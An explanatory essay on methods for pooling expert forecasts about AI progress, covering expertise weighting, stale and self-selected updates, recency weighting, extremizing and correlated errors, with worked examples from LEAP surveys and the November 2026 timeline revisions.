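Differences in how people use a rating scale may average out across thousands of forecasters, but with only 30 specialists they can determine the result. One researcher may reserve a 5 for perhaps three people in the world, while another gives herself a 5 for having published on the topic. Since each person's ratings in the tournament were so stable, much of the variation between specialists could come from such differences in how they use the scale.

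If everyone rates their expertise on several questions, organisers can correct for differences in how people use the scale by subtracting each person's average from their ratings. Someone who gives himself a 5 on everything then gets the same weight on every question, while someone with a 4 on hardware and a 2 on labour markets gets more weight on hardware. The tournament's zero correlation doesn't rule out that these differences within a person's ratings are informative, which would fit the RAND finding that ratings carry information about particular questions. The method can't work for a survey that collects only one rating per person.

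The word "expertise" is also ambiguous. Predicting when AI will be able to do all human work takes knowledge of machine learning, economics and robotics, as well as skill at forecasting. An engineer who trains large models may honestly choose a 5, and so may a safety researcher who has spent ten years on the consequences of advanced AI, although neither has ever had a forecast scored. Separate ratings for technical knowledge, safety research and forecasting experience would at least show what people meant. They might not improve the pool, since DellaVigna and Pope measured seniority, topic knowledge and familiarity with the setting separately, and none of them helped.

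Respondents might also change their ratings if they knew how organisers would use them. Anyone who wants to raise or lower the published number can get more influence by choosing a 5, and no later event will show that the 5 was wrong.

### Weights from test questions

Equal weights avoid all of these problems. In the experiment on predicting results, DellaVigna and Pope found that the mean forecast of all 208 academics was more accurate than 96% of their individual forecasts. A typical academic was off by 169 points, the mean of five random academics by 114, and the mean of all 208 by 93. But equal weights ignore differences in skill, and there is good evidence that experts differ.

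Much of that evidence comes from Roger Cooke's "classical model", which weights experts by their answers to test questions. The organisers already know the answers to these questions, or will learn them soon. For each one, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. A well-calibrated expert should find the true value below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, between the 5th and 50th 45% of the time, between the 50th and 95th 45% of the time, and above the 95th 5% of the time. If s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fell in the four ranges and p₁ to p₄ are the expected shares, the model calculates

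D = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

where N is the number of test questions. The expert's "statistical accuracy" is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would get a D at least this large by chance, which the model reads off a chi-square distribution.

Two hypothetical experts each answer ten test questions. For the first, one true value falls below the 5th percentile, four fall in each of the two middle ranges, and one falls above the 95th percentile, so D is 0.89 and the statistical accuracy is 0.83. The second expert is overconfident. The counts, in the same order, are three, two, two and three, so D is 15.0 and the statistical accuracy is about 0.002.

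According to *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022), the model then multiplies each expert's statistical accuracy by an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The result is the expert's weight, but experts whose statistical accuracy is below a chosen cut-off get zero weight. Informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while statistical accuracy can vary by many orders of magnitude. Even if the second expert's answers were twice as informative as the first's, the second would receive less than 1% of the total weight.

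Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested the method on 49 studies with 530 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning. They set the weights using about 80% of each study's test questions and scored the pooled distributions on the rest. The weighted pool had a better combined score than the equally weighted pool in 42 of the 49 studies. It scored better because its distributions were sharper, though its average statistical accuracy was somewhat lower (0.43 against 0.54).

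They also checked whether the differences between experts might be luck. For each study, they shuffled the answers among the panel's members 1,000 times, which removes any lasting difference in skill. If skill didn't matter, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed the median of the shuffled panels in about half of the studies, but it did so in 42 of 49. So experts do differ in skill, and a few test questions can reveal differences that mostly don't show up in job titles and self-ratings.

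Cooke and colleagues used the same data to compare three ways of producing a single best estimate. Taking the mean of the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted pool's, while pooling their full distributions with equal weights gave errors only about 13% larger. The comparison also favours the weighted pool, because it was tested on the same questions used to set its weights. A survey may therefore gain more from asking people for full distributions than from finding out whose distributions are best.

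The weights can also be unstable. Cooke says that ten test questions can detect only large differences between experts, and that the best-scoring version of the model typically gives all the weight to one or two people. In an ice-sheet study with 20 experts, eight received weight in at least one possible split of the test questions. For seven of those eight, the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on the split.

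The organizers of an AI panel could ask its members test questions about next quarter's benchmark scores, chip shipments or the price of running a model. The answers would reveal overconfidence fairly quickly, but it is much less certain that they would identify good forecasters of the 2040s. In Tetlock's study, as Atanasov and Himmelstein report, calibration on short-term questions correlated at 0.53 with calibration on long-term ones, and calibration inside a person's specialty correlated at 0.39 with calibration outside it. Skill does carry over, but the long-term questions in that study still resolved soon enough for Tetlock to score them.

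### Past accuracy and agreement with peers

Past accuracy is the strongest indicator of a good forecaster wherever there is a record of it. The tournament's correlation of 0.74 is between random halves of the same questions, and the correlation across successive seasons is lower, at about 0.45. Even one scored prediction can help. DellaVigna and Pope found that academics who came 100 points closer on a single prediction were on average 9.5 points closer on the others, the only consistent sign of accuracy among the academics. The corresponding improvement was 24 points for students and 31 for online workers.

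Selecting people this way again worked best in mixed crowds. DellaVigna and Pope used that one prediction, along with confidence and effort, to pick the most promising fifth of the students. That group's mean forecast was off by 73 points, compared with 95 for all the academics. When they applied the same procedure to the academics, they couldn't find a subgroup that beat academics in general. A panel of hand-picked AI experts may be more like the academics than the students.

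Peer-based scores don't need outcomes. The simplest one replaces the outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's pooled forecast. If the pooled forecast is 30%, a person who says 40% scores 0.01 and a person who says 90% scores 0.36. A low average score over many questions means someone usually stays close to the crowd. Since crowds are more accurate than most of their members, such people should be accurate too.

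In the tournament, peer-based scores had a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy on other questions, or 0.52 when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question. In a separate study they describe, with 175 people forecasting 11 events, the correlation was 0.44. For an open tournament on existential risk, with questions lasting up to a century, they expect peer-based scores to be the most useful indicator. They expect past accuracy to be of little use there at first, and rate self-assessed expertise as of little use in any case.

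That prediction depends on the crowd being roughly right. Peer-based scores worked on geopolitical questions because the crowd's forecasts turned out to be accurate. If a whole field shares a mistake, the people who share it most fully get better scores, and anyone who has spotted it gets a worse one. Peer-based scores are better at finding poor forecasters than at distinguishing good ones, and Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that these scores may miss accurate people with unusual views.

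For AI catastrophe, the organisers would also have to decide whose consensus to use. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey said 5%, while the superforecasters in the Persuasion Tournament said about 0.4%. A person who gave either figure would look like the better forecaster when scored against the group that shared it. Whichever group the organisers chose, the weights would favour people who already agreed with it, and the pool would show less disagreement than the experts have.

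## What can be inferred when experts rarely update?

A consensus is only as current as the forecasts in it. Suppose ten experts each put an event at 20%. A year later, three of them say 50% and the other seven don't respond. Carrying the seven old forecasts forward gives a linear pool of 29%, while using only the new ones gives 50%. Choosing between these figures requires a guess about what the other seven experts now think.

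### Why a forecast is old

An expert may have left a forecast alone because she still believes it, because she hasn't looked at the question since, or because she has left the panel. The right pool depends on which of these is true of the seven:

| The seven silent experts | Linear pool |
|---|---|
| All still believe 20% | 29% |
| None has looked again, and all would say 50% if they did | 50% |
| Three still believe 20%, and four would say 50% if they looked | 41% |
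| All have left the panel | 50%, but from only three people |

Organisers usually can't tell which row applies, because an unanswered email looks the same in all of them. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* describes a partial remedy used on that public forecasting website. Users see their last prediction with its date, and can click a "reaffirm" button to enter the same number again as of today. A click shows that someone still holds their forecast, but when people don't click, organisers can't tell whether they haven't looked at the question again or have stopped participating.

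The geopolitical tournament also recorded confirmations, and Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) found in *Small steps to accuracy* that 19% of an average forecaster's entries repeated the previous number. Forecasters had a reason to return, because the organisers scored their latest forecast every day until they replaced it. Yet the average person in this fairly active sample changed a forecast on only 43 of the 113 questions they attempted. Most AI surveys give experts no comparable reason to return, so an old answer is even weaker evidence of what an expert thinks now.

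A forecast on a question with a fixed deadline can become outdated even if there is no news and the expert hasn't changed her mind. Suppose that at the end of 2025 an expert gave a 40% chance that some event would happen by the end of 2030, and thought the risk was the same every year. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2026, the same view implies a 34% chance. If it still hasn't happened by the end of 2028, the chance falls to 18%.

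### What a filter does with a long gap

The Kalman filter in the hierarchical model gives old answers partial weight, rather than carrying them forward at full weight or dropping them. The weight is smaller the further the crowd belief could have moved since the experts answered.

Suppose the estimate of the crowd belief has a variance of 0.05 in log-odds, and each week's shocks add 0.01. Nobody forecasts for 39 weeks, or nine months. Then ten experts answer, each with a noise variance of 2. If we ignore drift and set the bias factors to 1:

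variance after the gap = 0.05 + 39 × 0.01 = 0.44

noise variance of the ten new answers' mean = 2/10 = 0.2

weight on the new answers without a gap = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2) = 0.20

weight on the new answers after the gap = 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.2) = 0.69

If the old estimate was 20% and the new answers centre on 50%, the filter's estimate moves to 25% without a gap and to 39% after one. The filter's uncertainty also grows during the gap. The 95% range for the crowd belief widens from 14–28% at the start to 6–48% after nine months.

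All of this depends on the weekly shock variance of 0.01, which was an assumption. Other values give quite different results:

| Weekly shock variance | Variance after 39 weeks | Weight on new answers | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.089 | 0.31 | 28% |
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.69 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 3.95 | 0.95 | 48% |

The filter's estimates can therefore span nearly the whole gap between carrying old answers forward and dropping them. To choose a row, a researcher has to estimate the shock variance from how much the crowd belief has moved in the past, but two or three survey waves contain very little information about that variance.

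Two waves give only one change in the crowd belief. Even if both waves measured that belief perfectly, the 95% confidence interval for a variance estimated from one change would run from a fifth of the estimate to about 1,000 times it. Three equally spaced waves give two changes, and the interval still runs from about a quarter of the estimate to 40 times it. With 24 changes, which a panel could collect by asking the same question monthly for two years, the interval narrows to between 0.6 and 1.9 times the estimate.

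Real waves also contain noise. The difference between two waves of ten people each has a noise variance of 0.4, about the same as the 0.39 that nine months of shocks contribute in the example. Distinguishing the shocks from the noise would require a large panel.

Borrowing a shock variance from the geopolitical tournament wouldn't help much. The Nikkei question had a shock variance of 0.039 a day, or 0.27 a week, and at that rate the filter would give almost no weight to forecasts from nine months earlier. That may be right for a question about a share index that closes in a few weeks, but opinion about what AI will do by 2040 probably moves more slowly in an ordinary week. Researchers could instead estimate one shock variance for many AI questions together, but the same news moves forecasts on most of them at once, so fifty questions over nine months would provide far fewer than fifty independent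 changes.

### Simpler ways to favour recent forecasts

Many forecasting platforms simply give newer forecasts more weight instead of using a model. Metaculus, for example, calculates its community prediction as a recency-weighted median of users' forecasts, according to its FAQ. *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Han, 2023) explains the rationale for this approach, which is that individual forecasts should improve as an event approaches and relevant information accumulates. But favouring recent forecasts also shrinks the crowd, so organisers have to balance recency against crowd size.

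Hassoun, MacKay and Powell (2025), in *Kairosis*, tested how well several methods strike that balance on 650 Metaculus questions. On average, the questions stayed open for 145 days and drew 893 forecasts. They pooled the forecasts available at an early, a middle and a late point while each question was open. One method kept only the most recent 20% of forecasts. Another reduced each forecast's weight by a constant proportion every time a newer one arrived.

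Kairosis, a method for pooling forecasts, estimates when opinion last changed. For each possible moment, it counts how many forecasts before and after fell into each of five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). The more the two sets of counts differ, the more probable it is that opinion changed at that moment. The method then weights each forecast by the probability that it came after the latest change. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, it found a probable change in early August 2017. Two months later, it gave forecasts made after that date weights of 0.8 to 1.0 and earlier ones weights below 0.25.

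| Weighting | Brier score of weighted median | Brier score of weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts equal | 0.143 | 0.147 |
| Most recent 20% only | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Steady decay | 0.151 | 0.149 |
| Kairosis | 0.137 | 0.140 |

Steady decay did worse than no weighting, probably partly because it left the equivalent of only about 19 equally weighted forecasts, too few to average out much noise. That can't be the whole explanation, because Hassoun and colleagues report that the exact rate of decay mattered little. Ungar and colleagues had found that decay over a couple of days improved forecasts in the geopolitical tournament, so its value seems to depend on the crowd and the questions. Kairosis improved on the plain median by about 4%, a modest gain for a method that needs hundreds of forecasts to find its change points.

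AI surveys rarely have hundreds of forecasts spread over time. The most recent 20% of 59 safety leaders would be 12 people, and a survey with two waves has only one possible change point. Kairosis also can't distinguish a change of opinion from a change of respondents, because it uses anonymous forecasts. If a group of optimists stopped forecasting in August, the counts would shift just as if they had changed their minds.

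When news comes in bursts, it is better to judge how outdated forecasts are by what the forecasters could have known than by the forecasts' age. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* does this for AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose 413 participants answered either before or after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, came 41st overall but 8th among the 138 people who answered before the announcement. The overall ranking compared him with 275 people who had seen the announcement, which was important evidence he didn't have.

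### What frequent updaters are like

Weighting by recency also gives more weight to people who update often, since they will usually have the newest forecasts. That would have helped in the tournament. Atanasov and Himmelstein's correlations between updating and accuracy don't show when the advantage appears, but Atanasov and colleagues analyzed each person's first and last forecasts on a question separately. Frequent updaters were no more accurate than others at the start, but by the end, how often people updated was the best predictor of accuracy. Frequent updaters therefore seem to have gained their advantage by following the news.

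Update size showed nearly the opposite pattern. Forecasters who made small updates were already more accurate in their first forecasts, and much of that advantage had disappeared by their last. Their updates were small largely because they had less to correct. The average update was 20 percentage points in the main sample, compared with 11 for superforecasters.

Atanasov and colleagues also tested whether forecasters' updates were too small or too large by recalculating everyone's final forecasts with larger or smaller updates. Making the updates 20% to 30% larger improved the average Brier score by only 0.3%, so the updates were close to the best size on average. If the same held for AI experts, pooling methods would gain little from correcting the size of experts' updates and much more from dealing with forecasts that nobody revises. But the tournament's questions had a median length of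 81 days and its forecasters could see their scores, while people who estimate what AI will do in the 2040s get no such feedback.

People are also consistent in how often they update. Their update frequencies on one random half of the questions correlated at 0.98 with their frequencies on the other half. A panel could therefore learn fairly quickly which members revisit their forecasts, and treat a long silence from a frequent updater as a sign that she still holds her view.

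Among people who updated equally often and by similar amounts, those who confirmed their existing forecasts more often were slightly less accurate. A reaffirm button would let experts show organisers that they stand by a forecast, but it may also make it easier to repeat a number without much thought.

### Silence as evidence

The filter treats a week without forecasts as uninformative, which is wrong if experts are more likely to submit a forecast when they have changed their minds.

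Suppose 100 experts put an event at 20%, and then news persuades 30 of them to move to 50%. The average view of all 100 is now 29%. If 60% of those who changed their minds submit a new forecast but only 10% of the others do, organisers receive 18 forecasts of 50% and 7 of 20%.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| True average of all 100 | 29.0% |
| New answers only | 41.6% |
| Old answers carried forward | 25.4% |

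Using only the new answers overstates the change because the converts were more likely to reply. Carrying old answers forward understates it because 12 converts never replied. When opinion moves mainly in one direction and people who have changed their minds are more likely to reply, the true figure usually lies between these two results. In the example with ten experts, that means between 29% and 50%.

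More new forecasts won't narrow the range if they come from the same self-selected people. Organisers would do better to choose some of the non-responders at random and press them for an answer. In this example, a random sample of the 75 experts who didn't reply would estimate their average, which is 24.8%. Weighting that figure by 75% and the average of the original replies by 25% gives the average for all 100 experts, 29%. This works only if nearly everyone in the follow-up sample responds, so paying a small sample generously is better than sending everybody another reminder.

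Silence can also be strong evidence that nothing has changed. Suppose 20 experts follow a question closely and can revise their forecasts with one click, and anyone who changes her mind has an even chance of doing so within a month. If ten had changed their minds, the chance that none of them would revise is about one in a thousand. A month without revisions after major news would then suggest that the news had changed few minds. A Kalman filter can't use this evidence, because its variance grows by the same amount whether 20 attentive experts saw no reason to revise or nobody asked them.

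### Changed minds and changed respondents

Surveys that ask everyone again avoid stale forecasts, but a change in who answers can still look like a change in opinion. Suppose 100 experts answer the first wave with an average of 20%, and 60 of them return for the second wave with an average of 26%. The average has risen by six points, but the 60 who returned had averaged 24% in the first wave, while the 40 who dropped out had averaged 14%. Only two of the six points come from experts changing their forecasts. Only a panel can show this, because the calculation requires both answers from the same person.

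The best example so far for AI is LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040, which the panel answered in mid-2025 and again between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Besides level 8, the "technology of the century", the scale includes 7 for a "technology of the decade" such as credit cards, 9 for a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and 10 for something comparable to the rise of humans. Participants gave a probability for each level, and the Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's average. Its comparison covers the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, along with members of the public:

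| | Mid-2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Answers rose by more than a point for 15% of participants and fell by more than a point for 11%, so most of the large individual changes cancelled out. Some may not have been changes of mind, since people often give somewhat different answers when asked a difficult question twice.

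The average shift is still probably real. If individual changes roughly follow a normal distribution, those percentages imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The panel has only 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 people were experts. The standard error of the experts' average change is therefore at most about 0.06, less than a third of their 0.20 rise. The evidence that superforecasters moved further than experts is weaker, because the difference of 0.19 between their changes is only about one and a half standard errors.

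The level that people considered most likely changed more visibly. The share of experts who gave their highest probability to "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most common choice was "technology of the decade" in 2025, at 38%, and "technology of the century" in 2026, at 43%. These figures make the shift look larger because a small change in someone's probabilities can change which level they consider most likely.

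Dropouts could still explain the result, since about a third of the panel's experts and superforecasters are missing from the comparison. If there was no average change across all experts, the missing ones must have moved down by about 0.4 points on average, twice as far as the others moved up. That seems unlikely, though the average change across all experts could easily have been smaller than the comparison shows.

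Even within one wave of a survey, people answer on different dates. The same wave asked about a benchmark from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. When the survey opened, the best result at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. People who answered in the last three days could have known that the record had doubled.

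### The revisions of November 2026

LEAP recorded a slow drift. Six months later, several prominent forecasters revised their views abruptly.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes its forecasts often enough for readers to tell when they changed. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, announced a tentative plan for quarterly updates and reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published on 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

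Less than three months later, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

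Their main reason was a new report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

On 13 November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel announced a similar change. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected it by 2030 and possibly as early as 2027, citing AI's rapid progress in mathematics and METR's report. Patel described changing position over three months, but a filter that received only the published forecasts would record this gradual change as a jump on a single day.

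Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, suspected that many of the November revisions were late in the same way, with people "fixing their failure to update previously". If so, part of the apparent shock came from people correcting outdated forecasts. The AI Futures Project's regular updates make this easier to check, because its August post shows what the group thought before the report.

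### Can normal shocks describe a jump?

The hierarchical model's normal shocks are a poor fit for sudden revisions like these, as they were for the coast guard officer's death in the tournament. Suppose a group's probability that some AI milestone will arrive by the end of 2027 rises from 15% to 60% between August and November, an increase of 2.1 in log-odds. With a weekly shock variance of 0.01, the standard deviation over those twelve weeks is about 0.35, so the increase is about six standard deviations.

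One such change in an otherwise quiet year raises the estimated weekly shock variance from 0.01 to about 0.1. After any nine-month gap, the model then gives ten new forecasts 95% of the weight, even if little has happened in that time.

A better description would allow two kinds of week. Give each week a 98% chance of an ordinary shock, with variance 0.01, and a 2% chance of a large one, with variance 4. Start again from an estimate with variance 0.05 and let ten new forecasts arrive a week later:

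| Gap between new forecasts and old estimate, in log-odds | Probability of a large shock | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 24% |
| 2.1 | 94% | 91% |

With only ordinary shocks, the filter would close 23% of the gap in both cases. With two kinds of shock, it adjusts slowly after a small surprise and quickly after a large one, which is closer to how a sensible reader would treat the November forecasts. However, the analyst has to choose the 2% and the variance of 4, because a few years of AI surveys contain too few jumps to estimate either.

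The ten forecasts also have to be reasonably independent, and the November revisions weren't. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) discussed the METR report the day after its publication and thanked Kokotajlo and Lifland for comments. Cotra works at METR but didn't work on that report. Patel thanked Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project for help with researching and writing the essay. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) was already shortening his timelines and cited Patel's interview with Paul Christiano as a further reason. If METR's estimate is too high, several of these forecasts are wrong in the same direction, and averaging them won't remove the error. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

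Other specialists were less convinced. Mowshowitz thought the shift was in the right direction but gave a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 less than a 50% chance, and worried that some people were overreacting. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance to AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Erdil's numbers became public in a conversation with Kokotajlo that Patel had arranged. A researcher who read the METR report and saw no reason to change a forecast would have had much less reason to write about it.

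This kind of selection can cause larger errors when the model allows for jumps. If ten people who have changed their minds publish new forecasts and everyone else stays silent, the estimate from the version with two kinds of shock will move nine tenths of the way to the new forecasts, as if the whole field had moved.

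## Can pooled forecasts be corrected before their questions resolve?

Even if every expert had answered this week, the pool of their forecasts could still be badly calibrated. The pooled forecasts in the geopolitical tournament were underconfident, and researchers could correct that because they had past outcomes from which to estimate how much more extreme to make them. Most long-range AI questions have no outcomes yet, so anyone correcting a pool of AI forecasts now must rely on theory, results from another subject, or the few short-run AI questions that have already resolved.

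### Why averaging makes forecasts timid

A pooled forecast can need sharpening even if none of the forecasters is biased. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that a weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and lacks sharpness.

An example from Satopää and colleagues helps to show why. A basket holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one at random, and two forecasters estimate the probability that it is the two-headed one. Each of them sees one flip. Tails proves that the coin is fair, so a forecaster who sees tails says 0%. One who sees heads says 67%, and over many rounds the coin does have two heads in two thirds of those cases. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but if they see different flips, their mean forecast isn't:

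| What they see | How often | Mean forecast | How often the coin is two-headed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 62.5% | 67% | 80% |
| One head, one tail | 25% | 33% | 0% |
| Two tails | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |

The mean is too low in the first row and too high in the second. Doubling the mean's log-odds turns 67% into 80% and 33% into 20%, which improves the average Brier score from 0.139 to 0.110. Someone who had seen both flips would score 0.100.

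When calibrated forecasters disagree more, their average is more underconfident. If the mean forecasts in the table were calibrated, their average Brier score would be 7/36, but it is actually 5/36. The gap of 2/36 is twice the average variance between the two forecasts. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that this relationship holds in general. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the middle half of answers on full automation by 2048 ran from 1% to 60%, so a linear pool of those answers should be very underconfident if each researcher is calibrated. But overconfident researchers would also produce a spread that wide, and their average might need no sharpening.

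Baron and colleagues give two reasons why the pooled forecasts of real crowds seem too close to 50%. One is that probabilities stop at 0% and 100%. If the best available estimate is 95%, a forecaster can err upwards by at most five points but downwards by many more. Errors of 2 in log-odds in either direction turn 95% into 99.3% or 72%, which average 86%. The median avoids this problem, and arguably the log-odds pool does too.

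The other reason affects all three pools. Forecasters know that they lack some relevant information, so they move their forecasts towards 50%. Each may be right to do so, but together they have more information than any one of them, so the pooled forecast should be moved less. If every forecaster multiplies their log-odds by a factor c, below 1, to allow for missing information, multiplying the pool's log-odds by 1/c reverses the adjustment.

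This works only if somebody in the crowd has information that the others lack. Baron and colleagues expect less need for sharpening on questions with a lot of uncertainty that no available information could remove. Much of the uncertainty about AI in the 2040s is probably of this kind, because it depends on discoveries and political decisions that nobody has made yet.

### When forecasters share information

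If both forecasters in the coin example see the same flip, they have only one piece of evidence between them. Their mean forecast is then already right, and sharpening makes it worse:

| Average Brier score | Different flips | Same flip |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 0.139 | 0.167 |
| Mean forecast, log-odds doubled | 0.110 | 0.180 |
| Best possible | 0.100 | 0.167 |

When both forecasters say 67%, nobody can tell from their answers which column applies. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) describes the same problem for experts whose evidence follows a normal distribution: the average needs no sharpening if their evidence is fully correlated, but needs a lot if it is independent.

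For cases in between, Satopää and colleagues derive a formula. There are N forecasters, and each uses a share δ of all the information that will decide the outcome. Any two of them have a proportion λ of their information in common, and the whole group together uses a share δ′. Then

typical best multiplier = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ) × √((1 − δ) / (1 − δ′))

The multiplier applies on the probit scale, which is similar to log-odds. For two forecasters who each use 30% of the information, it is 2.6 if none of their information overlaps, 1.5 if half does, and 1.0 (no sharpening) if all of it does. These are medians, and the best multiplier for a particular question can take any value, even negative. Satopää and colleagues show that, outside trivial cases, a small push away from 50% is more likely to help than to harm. Their model assumes that each forecaster is calibrated and that the event starts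 with a 50% chance. They expect the right amount of sharpening to rise with expertise and diversity, and to fall when people share sources or the problem is hard. AI specialists are knowledgeable, which favors more sharpening, but they read many of the same reports about a very hard problem, which favors less.

Shared information can even mean that the pool should move in the opposite direction. In *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017) measure how extreme a forecast is by its distance from the base rate. This choice matters a great deal for uncommon events. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%.

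One of their models shows how far this can change the correction. Take an event that happens 10% of the time, and let everybody treat that base rate as equivalent to having seen one occurrence in ten cases. Two experts each study ten further cases, and each finds that the event happened in five:

each expert: (1 + 5) / (10 + 10) = 30%

someone with all the data: (1 + 5 + 5) / (10 + 10 + 10) = 37%

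The pool should rise from 30% to 37%, away from the base rate. Doubling its log-odds would lower it to 16%.

Now let the experts have ten cases in common, in eight of which the event happened, and ten cases each of their own, in only one of which it happened:

each expert: (1 + 8 + 1) / (10 + 10 + 10) = 33%

someone with all the data: (1 + 8 + 1 + 1) / (10 + 10 + 10 + 10) = 27.5%

Here the average gives too much weight to the shared cases and should move back towards 10%. For example, the AI Futures Project and Patel cited the same METR report when they shortened their AI timelines in November 2026. If their other evidence pointed less strongly towards shorter timelines, a good pool would have moved less than they did.

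AI questions also lack an agreed base rate. A 20% forecast for full automation within 15 years is below 50%, but perhaps well above a base rate drawn from the history of other technologies. Sharpening the forecast away from 50% lowers it, while sharpening it away from a base rate of 5% raises it. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* proves that, under certain conditions, sharpening away from a known base rate can beat every method that ignores the base rate. This result is of little use if the experts disagree about the base rate.

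### How much to sharpen

The amount of sharpening can't be derived from theory, so the hierarchical model's calibration step estimates it from resolved questions. Borrowing a multiplier from the tournament for AI forecasts would still leave a wide range to choose from. Baron and colleagues found best multipliers from 1.78 to 3.08 for their four pools, which would turn a 20% forecast into anything from 7.8% to 1.4%. In later research they also found best multipliers below 1, presumably because people's judgements had been much too extreme. A multiplier of 0.7 would turn 20% into 27%.

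Even 80 questions don't determine the multiplier very precisely. Baron and colleagues estimated 2.43 for the mean of the self-described experts, and their results imply a standard error of roughly 0.45. When they refitted the multiplier, leaving out a different question each time, the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.05. Those estimates vary little because they share nearly all their questions, so the jackknife formula multiplies their standard deviation by about nine to get the standard error. With 15 questions of the same kind, the standard error would be about 1.0.

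Baron and colleagues also left out one question that seemed misleading, on which the mean forecast was on the wrong side of 50%. Nobody can recognise such questions in advance. Sharpening hurts accuracy most on them, so omitting one makes the best multiplier look larger.

The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* accepts that sharpening has performed well in practice, but objects that it gives the analyst an extra parameter to choose. Without outcomes to constrain that choice, an analyst could turn the same survey answers into 1% or 27% and cite a precedent for either.

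### How many independent opinions does a survey contain?

Sharpening corrects timidity, but experts can also be wrong together. Say that each expert's log-odds equal the right answer plus an error with variance σ², and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ. The sum of n errors contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

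variance of the mean = (σ² / n) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

A group of m experts with independent errors would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey and a correlation of 0.3, this is 2,778 / 834.1, or about 3.3.

| Experts | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
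| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 59 | 37 | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 339 | 77 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ. Clemen and Winkler (1985) reached the same general conclusion in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. At a correlation of 0.3, the 59 safety leaders are almost as informative as the 2,778 researchers would be.

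The correlation here is between people's errors, which is different from whether they agree. Experts can disagree widely and still all be too low. The answers show only how far apart the experts are, so the usual margin of error misses any error they share. For example, if a survey of 2,778 people has a log-odds pool of 20% and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds between individual answers, the 95% interval runs from 19% to 21% when errors are independent. When errors have a correlation of 0.3, it runs from 2% to 76%.

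The 0.3 is only an illustration, because measuring the correlation requires outcomes. A researcher could take many resolved questions, record whether each expert's median was above or below the true value, and count how often the experts missed on the same side.

Recruiting different kinds of people helps more than recruiting more of the same kind. Two large groups with a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between them have a combined effective sample size of 6.7. If the correlation between the groups is 0.2, the effective sample size falls to 4.

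(The fraction in this formula also appears in the sharpening formula, with information overlap λ in place of ρ. A large crowd that draws on the same few sources is therefore worth few independent experts and gives little reason to sharpen.)
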